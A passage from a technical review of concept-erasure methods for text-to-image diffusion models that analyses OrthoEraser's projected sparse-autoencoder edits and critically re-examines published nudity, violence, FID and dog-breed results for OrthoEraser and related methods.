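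Because projection is linear, the method can project each sensitive neuron's dictionary vector once, in advance:

d\* = Σ z_i w_i\*,  with w_i\* = (I − QQᵀ)w_i

While the model runs, OrthoEraser is equivalent to plain suppression with altered vectors, and only the amounts z_i change from prompt to prompt. Shi and colleagues' cost analysis includes a pass through the autoencoder's encoder for the activation being edited, so the edit grows with the sensitive neurons' activations and vanishes when none of them fires. OrthoEraser therefore alters harmless prompts less than SNCE, which subtracts the same vector from every prompt, but it does nothing to a prompt that evokes the target without making a listed neuron fire.

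The edit adds little computation compared with the denoiser's billions of operations. The QR decomposition happens once, before the model is in use, and the text encoder processes each prompt only once. With a dictionary as large as SNCE's, encoding one token position takes about 2.4 million multiplications (768 × 3,072), and the projection takes far fewer.

### The edit in numbers

The earlier two-dimensional example has a target direction v = (1, 0), a harmless direction u = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation h = 2v + 3u = (3.8, 2.4). Suppose that the autoencoder estimates the target's amount correctly, so that d_raw = 2v = (2, 0), and that u is the only protected vector. The overlap between d_raw and u is 1.2, so the protected part is 1.2u = (0.72, 0.96), and

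d\* = (2, 0) − (0.72, 0.96) = (1.28, −0.96)

| Edit | Resulting vector | Reading along v | Reading along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.8, 2.4) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Plain suppression, subtract d_raw | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 | 3 |
| Subtract d\* (λ = 1) | (2.52, 3.36) | 2.52 | 4.2 |
| Subtract 1.56d\* | (1.8, 3.9) | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Subtract 3d\* | (−0.04, 5.28) | −0.04 | 4.2 |

With λ = 1, the reading along u stays at 4.2, as the constraint requires. The reading along v falls by only 1.28, whereas plain suppression lowers it by 2.

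It is debatable whether 4.2 is the right value to preserve, because it includes 1.2 from the target. Plain suppression leaves 3, the reading the prompt would have had without the target. The projected edit is d\* = 2v − 1.2u, so subtracting it removes two units of the target and adds 1.2 units of the harmless concept.

There are still two reasons to keep the original value. First, the amounts z_i are estimates, and if the autoencoder attributes part of the harmless concept to the target, plain suppression subtracts too much and the reading falls below 3. Second, the later layers may depend on the reading itself, regardless of which concepts contributed to it, in which case holding it constant helps preserve the rest of the picture. But if the estimates are accurate and the later layers respond to the true amounts, the projection introduces a change that plain suppression would have avoided.

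### How strong the edit has to be

The projected edit is weaker than plain suppression because part of d_raw is missing from it. Let ρ be the share of d_raw's squared length that lies in the protected subspace:

ρ = ‖QQᵀd_raw‖² / ‖d_raw‖²

In the example, ρ = 1.44/4 = 0.36. Subtracting λd\* lowers the reading along the direction of d_raw by λ(1 − ρ)‖d_raw‖. Plain suppression lowers it by ‖d_raw‖, so the projected edit matches it when

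λ = 1/(1 − ρ)

which is about 1.56 here. The length of the edit is then ‖d_raw‖/√(1 − ρ), or 1.25 times that of plain suppression. The weight change in Double Projections grows by the same factor as the target approaches the retained concepts. CARE with γ close to zero removes the same 64% of the target's reading as OrthoEraser does at λ = 1, but Shi and colleagues can make up for the shortfall by increasing λ.

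Shi and colleagues chose λ = 3 after comparing images at several strengths. Below 3 some of the harmful content remained, and above 3 other content began to change. SNCE, the method of He and colleagues, does not project and uses 0.8 for nudity and 1.2 for violence. It also multiplies λ by a fixed amount taken from a word list, so the two methods' strengths are not quite on the same scale. A strength of 3 would exactly offset the projection if ρ, the share of the squared length of d_raw that lies in the protected subspace, were two thirds. Shi and colleagues do not report ρ, and it cannot be inferred from the strength alone. A high strength might also be needed because the sensitive neurons represent only part of the target, because the autoencoder underestimates their amounts, or because an edit to one layer must overshoot to have a lasting effect on later layers.

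A single λ also works poorly when several sensitive neurons fire in different combinations, because ρ then changes with the prompt. Setting λ = 3 removes 192% of the intended amount when d_raw comes mostly from a neuron with ρ = 0.36, but 60% when it comes mostly from one with ρ = 0.8. The model could instead calculate λ for each prompt as ‖d_raw‖²/‖d\*‖², since both lengths are known by then, but this value becomes very large when almost all of d_raw is protected.

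The readings along the coupled neurons' vectors stay exactly constant at the edited layer at any edit strength. The drift above λ = 3 must therefore come from harmless features outside the protected subspace or from the way later layers process the larger edit. In either case, holding these readings constant was not enough to preserve the image.

### Neurons that shift because a place became free

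Working through the algorithm's formulas raises doubts about two of its steps. These doubts do not come from Shi and colleagues' paper. One concerns the shift that defines a coupled neuron, because with a Top-K autoencoder, a neuron can shift strongly without overlapping with the target at all.

Suppose K = 2 and three neurons with mutually orthogonal vectors have values of 5, 3 and 2. The neuron with the value 5 is sensitive. Top-K keeps 5 and 3 and sets the third neuron to zero. Removing the sensitive neuron's contribution changes the values to 0, 3 and 2, so Top-K now keeps 3 and 2. The third neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, the largest shift among the harmless neurons. Its value before selection was 2 both times, so its activation changed only because the sensitive neuron no longer took one of the two places.

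*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) suggests that the selection often changes. Its experiments set one neuron to zero in an earlier layer's autoencoder and observed a later layer's autoencoder. With five public pairs of Top-K autoencoders, the later selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it changed, the neurons that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the total change in activations. With a pair of ReLU autoencoders, which do not limit how many neurons can be active, neurons that switched on or off accounted for only 5%. The Top-K selection changes often because many neurons lie just below the cutoff, so a small disturbance is enough to let one in.

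These percentages do not carry over directly to OrthoEraser, which encodes the same layer again after the subtraction. But the subtraction targets neurons that Top-K had selected. Whenever one of them drops out and an unselected neuron has a positive value, Top-K selects that neuron instead.

Wrongly listing a neuron as coupled can do harm even if its vector is orthogonal to the target. Protecting that vector alone removes nothing from d_raw, but the list has a fixed length, so the neuron may displace one that does overlap with the target. Protecting it alongside other vectors can also weaken the edit. In the two-dimensional example, the vector (0, 1) is orthogonal to the target, but together with u it spans the whole plane, so protecting both makes d\* zero and nothing is erased. In 768 dimensions a single extra vector would rarely have so large an effect, but any wrongly listed vector that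 overlaps with the protected part of d_raw increases ρ.

The problem is more serious when another neuron for the target takes the free place. The procedure treats any neuron that is not on the sensitive list as harmless. Feature absorption makes this case plausible. If the list includes a neuron for "naked" but not one for "topless", removing the first may allow the second to fire. The second neuron's large shift would make it count as coupled, and OrthoEraser would then protect part of what it is supposed to erase. Upman and colleagues observed a comparable effect in CARE. Of the sets of retained concepts they tried, the one closely related to the target gave the weakest erasure. They concluded that the protected subspace had absorbed the target's own direction.

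Comparing the neurons' values before the Top-K selection would avoid the false shifts. Subtracting d_raw changes the value of neuron j by exactly −e_j·d_raw, so a single dot product measures the coupling without encoding the activation again. In the example with three neurons, this dot product is zero for both harmless neurons. The overlap between a "topless" neuron and "naked" would remain a problem, and solving it requires a better list of sensitive neurons.

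### Constant readings and changing activations

The other doubtful step is that detection and protection use different vectors. Even without Top-K, the shift that makes a neuron coupled depends on its encoder row e_j, while the projection uses its dictionary vector w_j. The constraint w_j·d\* = 0 keeps the component along w_j constant, but the neuron's value still changes by −λe_j·d\*. That change is guaranteed to be zero only if e_j lies within the protected subspace, for example because it points in the same direction as w_j.

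In trained autoencoders the two vectors are often far apart. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57 between them. The paper explains that they would coincide if all features were at right angles, but a feature with close neighbours needs an encoder row that avoids responding to those neighbours. Accordingly, the cosine was lower for features that resembled others. This is a problem for OrthoEraser, because coupled neurons are supposed to be the ones that overlap with something else. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found an average of about 0.8 in the language model Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in its early layers, and much lower values in Llama-3.1-8B. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme form of the mismatch, in which a dictionary vector lies in the geometrically correct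 place but its neuron almost never fires because the Top-K step keeps selecting other neurons. None of these measurements comes from the text encoder of an image generator, so the size of the mismatch in OrthoEraser is unknown.

Even a small difference can matter. In the two-dimensional example, give the harmless neuron the encoder row (0.3, 1.025), which has a cosine of 0.94 with u, and leave out the centring term and the Top-K selection. For an activation of 3u, the neuron's value would be exactly 3, as it should be. The target raises it to 3.6:

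| Edit | Reading along u | Harmless neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain suppression | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract d\* (λ = 1) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Subtract 3d\* | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Plain suppression changes the neuron's activation from 3.6 to 3, so the neuron could count as coupled, although the change only corrects an overestimate. The projected edit shifts the activation by the same amount in the opposite direction, and by three times as much at λ = 3. If the encoder row were a multiple of u, the activation would stay constant, as intended. With many neurons in 768 dimensions, the errors could be smaller or larger than in this example, but the constraint does not control them.

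Projecting d_raw away from the coupled neurons' encoder rows, instead of their dictionary vectors, would keep the neurons' values before Top-K constant and take about the same amount of computation. It might not produce better images, because the denoiser never uses the autoencoder, and neither kind of vector necessarily matches the directions that the later layers of the text encoder respond to.

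In PEAK, Jiang and colleagues detect and protect the same quantity. They fine-tune the denoiser so that the activations of the selected target neurons fall while those of the other neurons match the original model's. To compare the original model with the copy being trained, they give both the same prompt and partly denoised image, and encode their activations with the same fixed autoencoder. This protects the harmless activations only as far as the training succeeds, whereas OrthoEraser's formula holds exactly for the readings it protects. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of nudity detections on I2P does not include OrthoEraser, so it does not show which approach preserves images better.

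### The assumptions behind the formula

Shi and colleagues state three assumptions. The first is that the model is approximately linear near the original activation. Their constraint applies to one layer, but the remaining layers of the text encoder and the whole denoiser are nonlinear, so they describe the projection as a first-order approximation to preserving the harmless content. The approximation works best for small edits because its leading error usually grows with the square of the edit's size. Raising λ from 1 to 3 therefore multiplies that error by about nine.

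Each block of CLIP's text encoder begins by rescaling the activation to a standard size, and this step alone is enough to break the exact guarantee. A simplified version of the step divides each vector in the two-dimensional example by its length. The edit leaves the reading along u at exactly 4.2 but changes the vector's length, so after the division the reading is 0.93 for the original activation, 1.00 after subtracting d\*, and 0.80 after subtracting 3d\*.

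They also assume that the dictionary vectors of the coupled neurons are linearly independent. Otherwise the matrix W_CᵀW_C has no inverse, though Shi and colleagues point out that a pseudoinverse would solve this. Exact dependence is unlikely to be the main problem in practice. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) derives directions for 100 object classes from an autoencoder in CLIP's image encoder. Most pairs overlap little, with an average cosine of 0.23, but "beetle" and "cockroach" reach 0.91, and "mouse" and "shrew" 0.89. Even these pairs are linearly independent. Subtracting the part of "cockroach" that lies along "beetle" leaves a vector about 41% as long as the original.

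If two coupled vectors are near-duplicates, with a cosine of 0.999, only about 4% of the second vector's length remains after its component along the first is removed, and much of that remainder may be an accident of training. The QR decomposition still scales the remainder to length one, so it takes up a full dimension of the protected subspace. A pseudoinverse does not help unless it also discards such weak directions. Discarding them would leave more room for the edit but protect the coupled vectors only approximately.

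The last assumption is that the autoencoder's dictionary completely represents both the target and the coupled harmless features. OrthoEraser subtracts its edit from the original activation, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in place. This preserves harmless details, but it also preserves any part of the target that the autoencoder missed, because d_raw cannot include it. Shi and colleagues argue that they reduce this problem by choosing the layer where the concepts are easiest to separate, but the attention score does not measure reconstruction error. They also acknowledge that a rare or abstract concept may have no neuron of its own, or may share one with harmless content. If a single neuron represents both nudity and bare skin, both share its one dictionary vector, and no projection can separate them. Shi and colleagues attribute this limitation to current autoencoders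 and expect better ones to reduce it. The formula would work unchanged with a better dictionary.

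## What the coupled-neuron experiments show

Shi and colleagues tested OrthoEraser on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using SNCE's protocol and an autoencoder with the same size, learning rate and batch size. In their comparison, OrthoEraser removed the most nudity and changed everyday images the least. But it differs from the other methods in more than the projection, so these results alone do not show that the improvement comes from protecting coupled neurons.

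### Results for nudity, violence and everyday scenes

The nudity comparison includes DuMo. *DuMo* (2025) describes it as a trained add-on that changes only the denoiser's skip connections, which link its early layers directly to its late ones.

| Method | All detected body parts | Breasts, genitalia, buttocks | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 646 | 304 | 31.34 | – |
| ESD | 121 | 33 | 30.90 | 16.88 |
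| RECE | 66 | 18 | 30.95 | 18.25 |
| DuMo | 34 | 13 | 30.87 | – |
| SNCE, twenty neurons | 17 | 8 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 4 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

After OrthoEraser's edit, NudeNet still detected three female breasts, one case of female genitalia and one belly. SNCE left as many female breasts and genitalia, so OrthoEraser's lower total, 5 against 17, comes entirely from four fewer male breasts, five fewer bellies and three fewer armpits. For the more revealing parts, breasts and genitalia, OrthoEraser left 4 detections and SNCE left 8, and two equally good methods would often differ by that much. Shi and colleagues also list female breasts among the categories where their method had the lowest count of any method, but DuMo left only one.

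Removing all detectable male nudity is still an achievement, because it is difficult for other methods. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity", NudeNet found 89 female body parts and one male part, so an edit aimed at that word acts mostly on images of women. RECE left 8 female and 10 male parts, although the unedited model had produced more than three times as many female parts as male ones.

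For violence, where lower is better, OrthoEraser scores 15.6%, between SNCE's 17.7% and RECE's 14.2%. Shi and colleagues say their method surpasses ESD and SNCE but don't mention that RECE did better. With 756 prompts, the three scores correspond to about 118, 134 and 107 images. If each image is an independent draw, chance alone typically produces a gap of about two percentage points between equally good methods, so these results don't establish a ranking.

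### Where the competing numbers come from

The nudity comparison's results for every competing method match those in He and colleagues' earlier table digit for digit, so Shi and colleagues evidently copied them instead of rerunning the methods. He and colleagues had taken many of the body-part counts from other papers.

In its row for Safe Latent Diffusion, *MACE* (2024) reports 47 armpits, 72 bellies, 3 buttocks, 21 feet, 39 female breasts and 1 case of female genitalia, followed by the male parts. Tables by He and colleagues, and later by Shi and colleagues, print these numbers in the same order under different headings, so the 72 bellies appear as 72 female genitalia. This explains why Safe Latent Diffusion, a safety method, seemed to more than triple the number of female genitalia.

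The copied row also comes from a test in which the unedited model produced 743 detections, but the table's baseline is 646. Jiang and colleagues counted 582 for the same model. All of these teams set NudeNet's threshold at 0.6, so other details of the set-up can change the baseline by more than a hundred detections. That variation is far too small to matter for OrthoEraser's lead over ESD, but it could affect its lead of twelve detections over SNCE.

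The FID values are harder to compare. He and colleagues' small sample of 3,000 images inflates theirs, while Shi and colleagues name the same collection of 30,000 captions but do not state how many images they generated. The same methods have very different scores in other papers:

| Method | *DuMo* | He and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1.82 | 22.87 | 46.21 |
| DuMo | 2.06 | – | – |
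| RECE | 2.82 | 18.25 | 42.19 |
| SPM | 4.42 | 16.64 | – |
| MACE | 7.46 | 23.45 | 54.09 |

Jiang and colleagues also report KID, a similar distance whose estimate is not inflated by small samples. RECE has an FID of 42.19 but a KID of 0.0000, meaning no measurable difference, so nearly all of its FID is probably sampling error. This error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images. In the extreme case where almost all of SNCE's FID of 16.64 is also sampling error, SNCE would score about 1.7 on 30,000 images, close to OrthoEraser's 1.15. The true difference between the two methods may be much larger.

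Shi and colleagues call OrthoEraser's FID of 1.15 an order-of-magnitude improvement over the next-best method's 16.64. On the scale in *DuMo*, which used 30,000 captions, 1.15 would still be the best score, but UCE's FID would be only 1.6 times as high and DuMo's 1.8 times. OrthoEraser would then have the fewest detections and, by a modest margin, the lowest FID.

The FIDs in *MACE* and *ActErase* (2026) are not comparable with OrthoEraser's. They evidently measure realism instead, because even the unedited model scores above zero (14.04 in *MACE*, and 17.00 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *ActErase*). Both papers report a lower FID for their erased model than for the original (13.42 and 16.65).

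The CLIP score fell by 0.01 with OrthoEraser and by 0.47 with SNCE. This is safer evidence that OrthoEraser changes little, because an average over captions does not depend systematically on the number of images. However, the score does not capture changes to an image that leave its caption accurate.

### What the ablations establish

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Shi and colleagues report the following variants:

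| Edit | Detections | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| OrthoEraser at layer 10 | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |
| OrthoEraser at layer 9 | 17 | – | – |
| OrthoEraser at layer 3 | 24 | – | – |
| Random neurons suppressed | 598 | – | – |
| Sensitive neurons amplified | 691 | – | – |
| Coupled neurons alone suppressed | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| "Coupled-aligned suppression" | 12 | 26.31 | 23.95 |
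| "Direct sensitive suppression" | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |

Erasure at each of the three layers tested removed more than 96% of the detections, so the choice among them affected only the last few, although Shi and colleagues conclude that choosing the right layer is crucial. They tested layer 10, which had the highest attention score, layer 9, which scored almost as high, and layer 3, the first peak. They did not test a layer with a low score, so the experiment can't show whether the score identifies good layers. The paper also calls the result for layer 3 a further drop, although 24 is the highest count of the three, and its table gives the reduction from 646 to 24 as 632 instead of 622.

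The 17 detections reported for layer 9 match the number SNCE left at that layer with twenty neurons. If Shi and colleagues ran OrthoEraser separately at layer 9, the full method, including projection, removed no more nudity there than SNCE did, and the improvement from 17 to 5 would come from moving to layer 10. If they reused SNCE's published result, the table compares two methods instead of two layers.

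Suppressing an equally large random set of neurons lowered the count only from 646 to 598, so it matters which neurons the method selects. But this test is easy to pass. If Shi and colleagues' autoencoder is as sparse as SNCE's, about one in a hundred neurons is active at any token position. Most neurons in a random set would then be silent, and suppressing them would change nothing. A harder test would use random neurons that fire as often and as strongly as the sensitive ones, or subtract a random vector of the same length.

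When Shi and colleagues increased the activations of the sensitive neurons instead, the count rose from 646 to 691. They call this strong causal evidence that the neurons control nudity. The direction of the change fits their claim, but the increase of 45 is slightly smaller than the decrease of 48 from suppressing random neurons. The effect may be small because amplification does nothing where the neurons are inactive, and prompts that already produce nude figures leave little room for more. The result of suppressing the sensitive neurons is much stronger evidence that they matter.

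Suppressing only the coupled neurons left 604 nudity detections and raised the FID to 25.86. These neurons therefore seem to contribute little to nudity and a lot to everyday images, as the method assumes. This partly addresses the concern that the coupled list might include overlooked neurons for the target, such as one for "topless". The list could still include such a neuron, because a neuron for "naked" could keep producing nude figures while the "topless" neuron is suppressed. Suppressing any set of frequently active neurons might also damage everyday images as badly, so the test does not show that coupled neurons are especially important to those images. Protecting randomly chosen active neurons instead would test whether the search for coupled ones is necessary.

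Shi and colleagues also remove the sensitive neurons' contribution and plot how far each group's activations shift. The coupled neurons shift a lot, and most others hardly shift. This follows from the definition, because the researchers selected the coupled neurons for their large shifts.

Only example images support the choice of λ = 3 as the edit strength that balances incomplete erasure against drift in the rest of the image. There are no detection counts or FIDs for the other strengths, so it is impossible to tell whether the projected edit offers a better trade-off than plain suppression, or whether a weaker plain edit would do as well.

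### The missing control

To isolate the projection, an experiment has to compare the full method with a version that differs only in lacking it. "Direct sensitive suppression" seems to be that version, and Shi and colleagues use its FID of 16.64 to argue that plain suppression harms concepts that share features with the target. But its three numbers (17, 30.87 and 16.64) are exactly those that He and colleagues published for SNCE with twenty neurons. An independent experiment with different neurons at a different layer would hardly reproduce all three. The row is almost certainly SNCE, which differs from OrthoEraser in several ways at once:

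| | SNCE | OrthoEraser |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the text encoder | 9 | 10 |
| Choice of neurons | Must be silent on neutral prompts | Largest difference between target and neutral prompts |
| Amount subtracted | Fixed by a list of words | Depends on the current prompt |
| Edit strength for nudity | 0.8 | 3 |
| Projection | No | Yes |

Of the differences between SNCE and OrthoEraser, the amount subtracted probably matters most for the FID. SNCE subtracts a fixed vector, which also alters the COCO captions used to compute the FID. OrthoEraser subtracts an amount that depends on the prompt, so if no sensitive neuron fires on a caption, the caption is left unedited at any edit strength. Plain suppression with the same prompt-dependent amounts would also leave that caption unedited.

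In the two-dimensional example, a harmless prompt with three units of u and none of the target has the vector (1.8, 2.4). Suppose the word list sets the fixed amount at two units of v. At a strength of 0.8, an SNCE-style edit subtracts 1.6v, which leaves (0.2, 2.4) and lowers the reading along u from 3 to 2.04. If the amount instead depends on the prompt, the vector stays at (1.8, 2.4) with or without the projection.

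Much of the improvement in FID could therefore come from leaving images for harmless prompts largely unchanged, with little contribution from the projection. This is an inference from the two papers' equations, and nobody appears to have measured it. It fits one set of Shi and colleagues' images, the maps of pixel differences between original and edited images for harmless prompts. These maps are almost blank, as they would be if the sensitive neurons had not fired.

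Some evidence suggests that the projection helps. The FID is 1.15 rather than zero, so if both models started from the same noise, the edit acted on at least some captions, and the projection may have limited the damage there. Shi and colleagues' selection rule also selects some neurons that fire on neutral prompts, which makes such edits more likely. On sensitive prompts, where the edit certainly acts, their example images preserve the original faces, backgrounds and lighting better than those of the competing methods. But a handful of examples cannot show how typical this is, and the comparison does not include OrthoEraser without its projection, so it cannot isolate the projection's effect.

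The row for "coupled-aligned suppression" could be the best evidence for the projection, but the paper gives no formula for it. The name suggests that Shi and colleagues subtracted only the part of d_raw inside the protected subspace, the part that OrthoEraser leaves out. If they did, and the amount depended on the prompt, the low CLIP score of 26.31 means that the sensitive neurons fire on many everyday captions, since the edit would otherwise have been zero. Plain suppression would then include the same damaging part, and the projection would be much of the reason OrthoEraser avoids the damage.

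Subtracting the protected part alone left only 12 detections, so on that reading the protected subspace would have to contain much of the target, which is a problem for the method. The images may also have deteriorated so far that NudeNet had little left to detect. If Shi and colleagues used a fixed vector, or also suppressed the coupled neurons, the row doesn't show how often the sensitive neurons fire.

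The missing control would subtract λd_raw at layer 10, with the same neurons and the same prompt-dependent amounts, but without the projection. Because the projection weakens the edit, the two versions should be compared at strengths that remove equal amounts of nudity, not only at λ = 3. Prompts about swimwear, classical sculpture or medical examinations would be a better test than COCO captions, which probably seldom activate the sensitive neurons. An easier check would be to raise λ well above 3 on COCO captions alone. If the FID hardly changed, the sensitive neurons would rarely be firing on those captions, and the projection would contribute little to the low FID.

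Later papers have not filled this gap. Jiang and colleagues cite OrthoEraser, but their own method is the only one based on sparse autoencoders in their main nudity comparison. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses an edit close in form to the control. The edit combines the dictionary vectors of the selected neurons in proportion to their current activations, with further weights for the denoising step and each neuron's rank. But *SharedSAE* edits the denoiser and takes its baseline values from another paper, so its results cannot substitute for a controlled test in the text encoder.

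OrthoEraser also appears to have no independent replication. Shi and colleagues do not link to any code, and they report each result as a single number, without repeated runs or margins of error. They do not state how many coupled neurons the method protects, so anyone running the control would first have to train a new autoencoder and guess the size of the protected subspace.

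## Where protecting other concepts runs out of room

How much of OrthoEraser's edit survives the projection depends largely on the number of coupled neurons, because each independent vector that the edit must avoid uses up one of the 768 dimensions. If the protected vectors had nothing to do with the target, protecting 100 independent directions would remove on average 100/768, or 13%, of a random edit's squared length, and making the edit 1.15 times as strong would compensate. Protecting 384 directions would remove half on average, and protecting all 768 would remove the whole edit.

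Protecting coupled neurons shrinks the edit more than their number suggests, because many of their vectors overlap with the target's. Protecting a single neighbour whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the target's removes 81% of the edit's squared length.

Moderate overlaps can add up to the same result. Ten protected vectors at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of only 0.3 to the target, remove 10 × 0.3² = 90% of the target's squared length. If the ten also have cosines of 0.3 with one another, the parts they remove overlap, and the loss is 24%. If the target lies entirely inside the protected span, the edit is zero at any strength, so nothing is erased.

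### Erasing hundreds of concepts

Shi and colleagues acknowledge this bottleneck for tasks such as removing hundreds of copyrighted concepts at once. Each new target adds coupled neurons to the protected set, which shrinks the null space available for the edit. In extreme cases, the edit is close to zero. If each target added ten independent vectors, 77 targets would use up all 768 dimensions.

They suggest two remedies but test neither. One is "block-diagonal orthogonalization", for which they give no formula. It presumably means dividing the targets into groups and, when editing for each group, protecting only that group's coupled neurons. The protected subspaces would stay small, but an edit for one group could disturb another group's coupled neurons.

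The other remedy is to penalise changes to the protected readings instead of forbidding them. One way to write this is

minimise ½‖d − d_raw‖² + (μ/2)‖W_Cᵀd‖²

where μ sets the size of the penalty. At μ = 0 the solution is plain suppression, and as μ grows it approaches OrthoEraser's projection. The following figures are for one protected neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 to the target. Each edit is scaled to remove one full unit of the target's reading:

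| Edit | Strength needed | Length of the edit | Change in the neighbour's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain suppression (μ = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Penalty with μ = 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Penalty with μ = 10 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| Full projection | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

A penalty avoids the extreme case in which nothing is erased, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Protecting the neighbour more requires a longer edit, which can disturb concepts that nobody listed for protection.

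### Damage to close neighbours

Tests on dog breeds and flowers show how severe the conflict can be, because their categories have so much in common. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a method called NLCE for such cases. It searches Wikipedia titles for concepts close to the target, drops abstract or rarely viewed ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity. It then edits the text's contribution to the cross-attention layers with the operator

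P_c = I − βP_F + γP_N P_F

P_F extracts the target's main directions and P_N those of its neighbours, both giving less weight to weaker directions. The second term removes the target, and the third restores the part of the removed vector that lies along the neighbours' directions. With β = γ = 1 and unweighted projections, the edit equals I − (I − P_N)P_F, the same form as OrthoEraser's edit at λ = 1. Like OrthoEraser, it would then remove less of the target as the neighbours' directions cover more of the target's.

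NLCE has two further steps that do not depend on free directions. It finds the parts of the image where the denoiser still attends to traces of the target, reduces that attention, and sets the strongest affected features to zero. GLoCE, an earlier method, also limits its edit to the target's region of the image but does not explicitly protect neighbouring concepts.

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues erased one dog breed, the Bluetick, and in another test ten breeds together. An image classifier then looked for the erased and the remaining breeds:

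| Method | Bluetick still recognised | Other breeds recognised | Ten erased breeds still recognised | Other breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.0% | 56.7% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 73.3% | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| MACE | 0.0% | 45.6% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| AdaVD | 0.0% | 60.8% | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| GLoCE | 28.0% | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| NLCE | 0.0% | 75.9% | 26.8% | 91.9% |

Erasing ten breeds with UCE, RECE or MACE also destroyed most of the other breeds. AdaVD and GLoCE preserved more of them but failed to erase many of the targets. NLCE best balanced erasure and preservation, although it led RECE by less than three points when erasing a single breed.

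NLCE preserved the other breeds better after erasing ten breeds than after erasing one, although erasing more should leave less room to protect the rest. A likely explanation is that, with several targets, NLCE first checks which of them the prompt names or resembles and applies only the matching operators. Prompts for other breeds may then pass through unedited, in which case most of the preservation comes from this check.

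Such a check cannot help when one prompt contains both the target and a neighbour. When prompts of the form "an image of [target] and [retained]" named two celebrities, NLCE kept the retained one recognisable in 93% to 97% of images. GLoCE did about as well, but UCE did so in only 57% to 59%. This is good evidence for restricting the edit to part of the image. For nudity, however, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues acknowledge that some content can still survive, and that raising β and lowering γ removes more of it but lowers image quality.

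### Erasing subtypes while keeping the general type

A target also shares features with the category it belongs to, as a bird species does with "bird" and a celebrity does with "person". *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows example images of "person" deteriorating as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 50. After 30 erasures within a category, models edited with several earlier methods could no longer produce coherent images of a person or a bird.

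Their method, SuPLoRA, uses a language model to group the targets by general type and trains one small addition to the weights for each group. For an input h, an edited layer gives

o = Wh + ABh

B reduces h to five numbers, and A turns them into a change in the output. Tu and colleagues choose B to be orthogonal to the text vectors that describe the general type, then freeze it and train only A. If h lies in the span of those vectors, Bh is zero and the output does not change, whatever the values in A. But they then merge all the groups into one matrix by a least-squares fit, which makes the protection approximate.

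After SuPLoRA erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together, classifiers still recognised 7.5% of the erased celebrities and 4.2% of the erased objects, compared with 9.9% and 7.8% for UCE. The CLIP score for the general types was 26.09 with SuPLoRA, 26.00 with SPM and 24.81 with UCE.

The ablation suggests that the orthogonal construction contributed little to this score. Training both A and B in the usual way gave 25.19. Freezing B at random values raised the score to 26.08, and choosing B to be orthogonal to the general type raised it to 26.21. That last gain of 0.13 is about as large as the 0.12 difference between the two scores Tu and colleagues report for the full method, 26.09 and 26.21.

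The number of dimensions may explain this. If the descriptions of the general type span ten dimensions, a random direction in 768 dimensions has on average only 1.3% of its squared length in that subspace. Random directions are therefore already almost orthogonal to a small protected subspace. Protection by projection matters more when the protected vectors are numerous or close to the target, which is also when it interferes most with erasure.

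*Forget-It-All* (2026) erases several target concepts without projection. It prunes the neurons that respond consistently to those concepts and spares those that support general image generation.

### One hundred edits in a row

Requests to remove artists or private individuals are likely to arrive over time, so each edit has to start from the weights that the previous ones left behind. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, tested 100 successive edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own method, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED. A vision-language model named the people in the images, and 1,000 COCO captions tested everyday scenes:

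| After 100 celebrity edits | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | CLIP score, everyday captions | FID, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | 0 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.28 | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

UCE and RECE reduced all images to noise or black, which removed every celebrity, including those the methods were meant to keep. When Wu, Lu and colleagues reran RECE with its usual three rounds per request, the run stopped at the 61st request because a matrix could no longer be inverted.

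UCE had already ruined the model when Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities in a single edit, so erasing concepts in sequence is probably not its main problem. SPEED preserved most of the other people in that test, so successive edits may have caused its larger loss here. But Wu, Lu and colleagues also ran SPEED without its filter for retained concepts, one of its most useful refinements, which may explain part of the decline.

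SPEED handled cartoon characters and other specific subjects better than artistic styles. After 100 edits, its FID on everyday captions was 78.0 for subjects and 188.8 for styles. UCE and RECE had FIDs above 225 in both tests.

The damage accumulates because each edit protects only a fixed list of concepts. For a single target, the change in the weights has the form Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ. The number βᵢ·c determines how strongly a text vector c triggers the edit, and αᵢ is the direction in which the output then moves. After N edits, the squared length of the total change is

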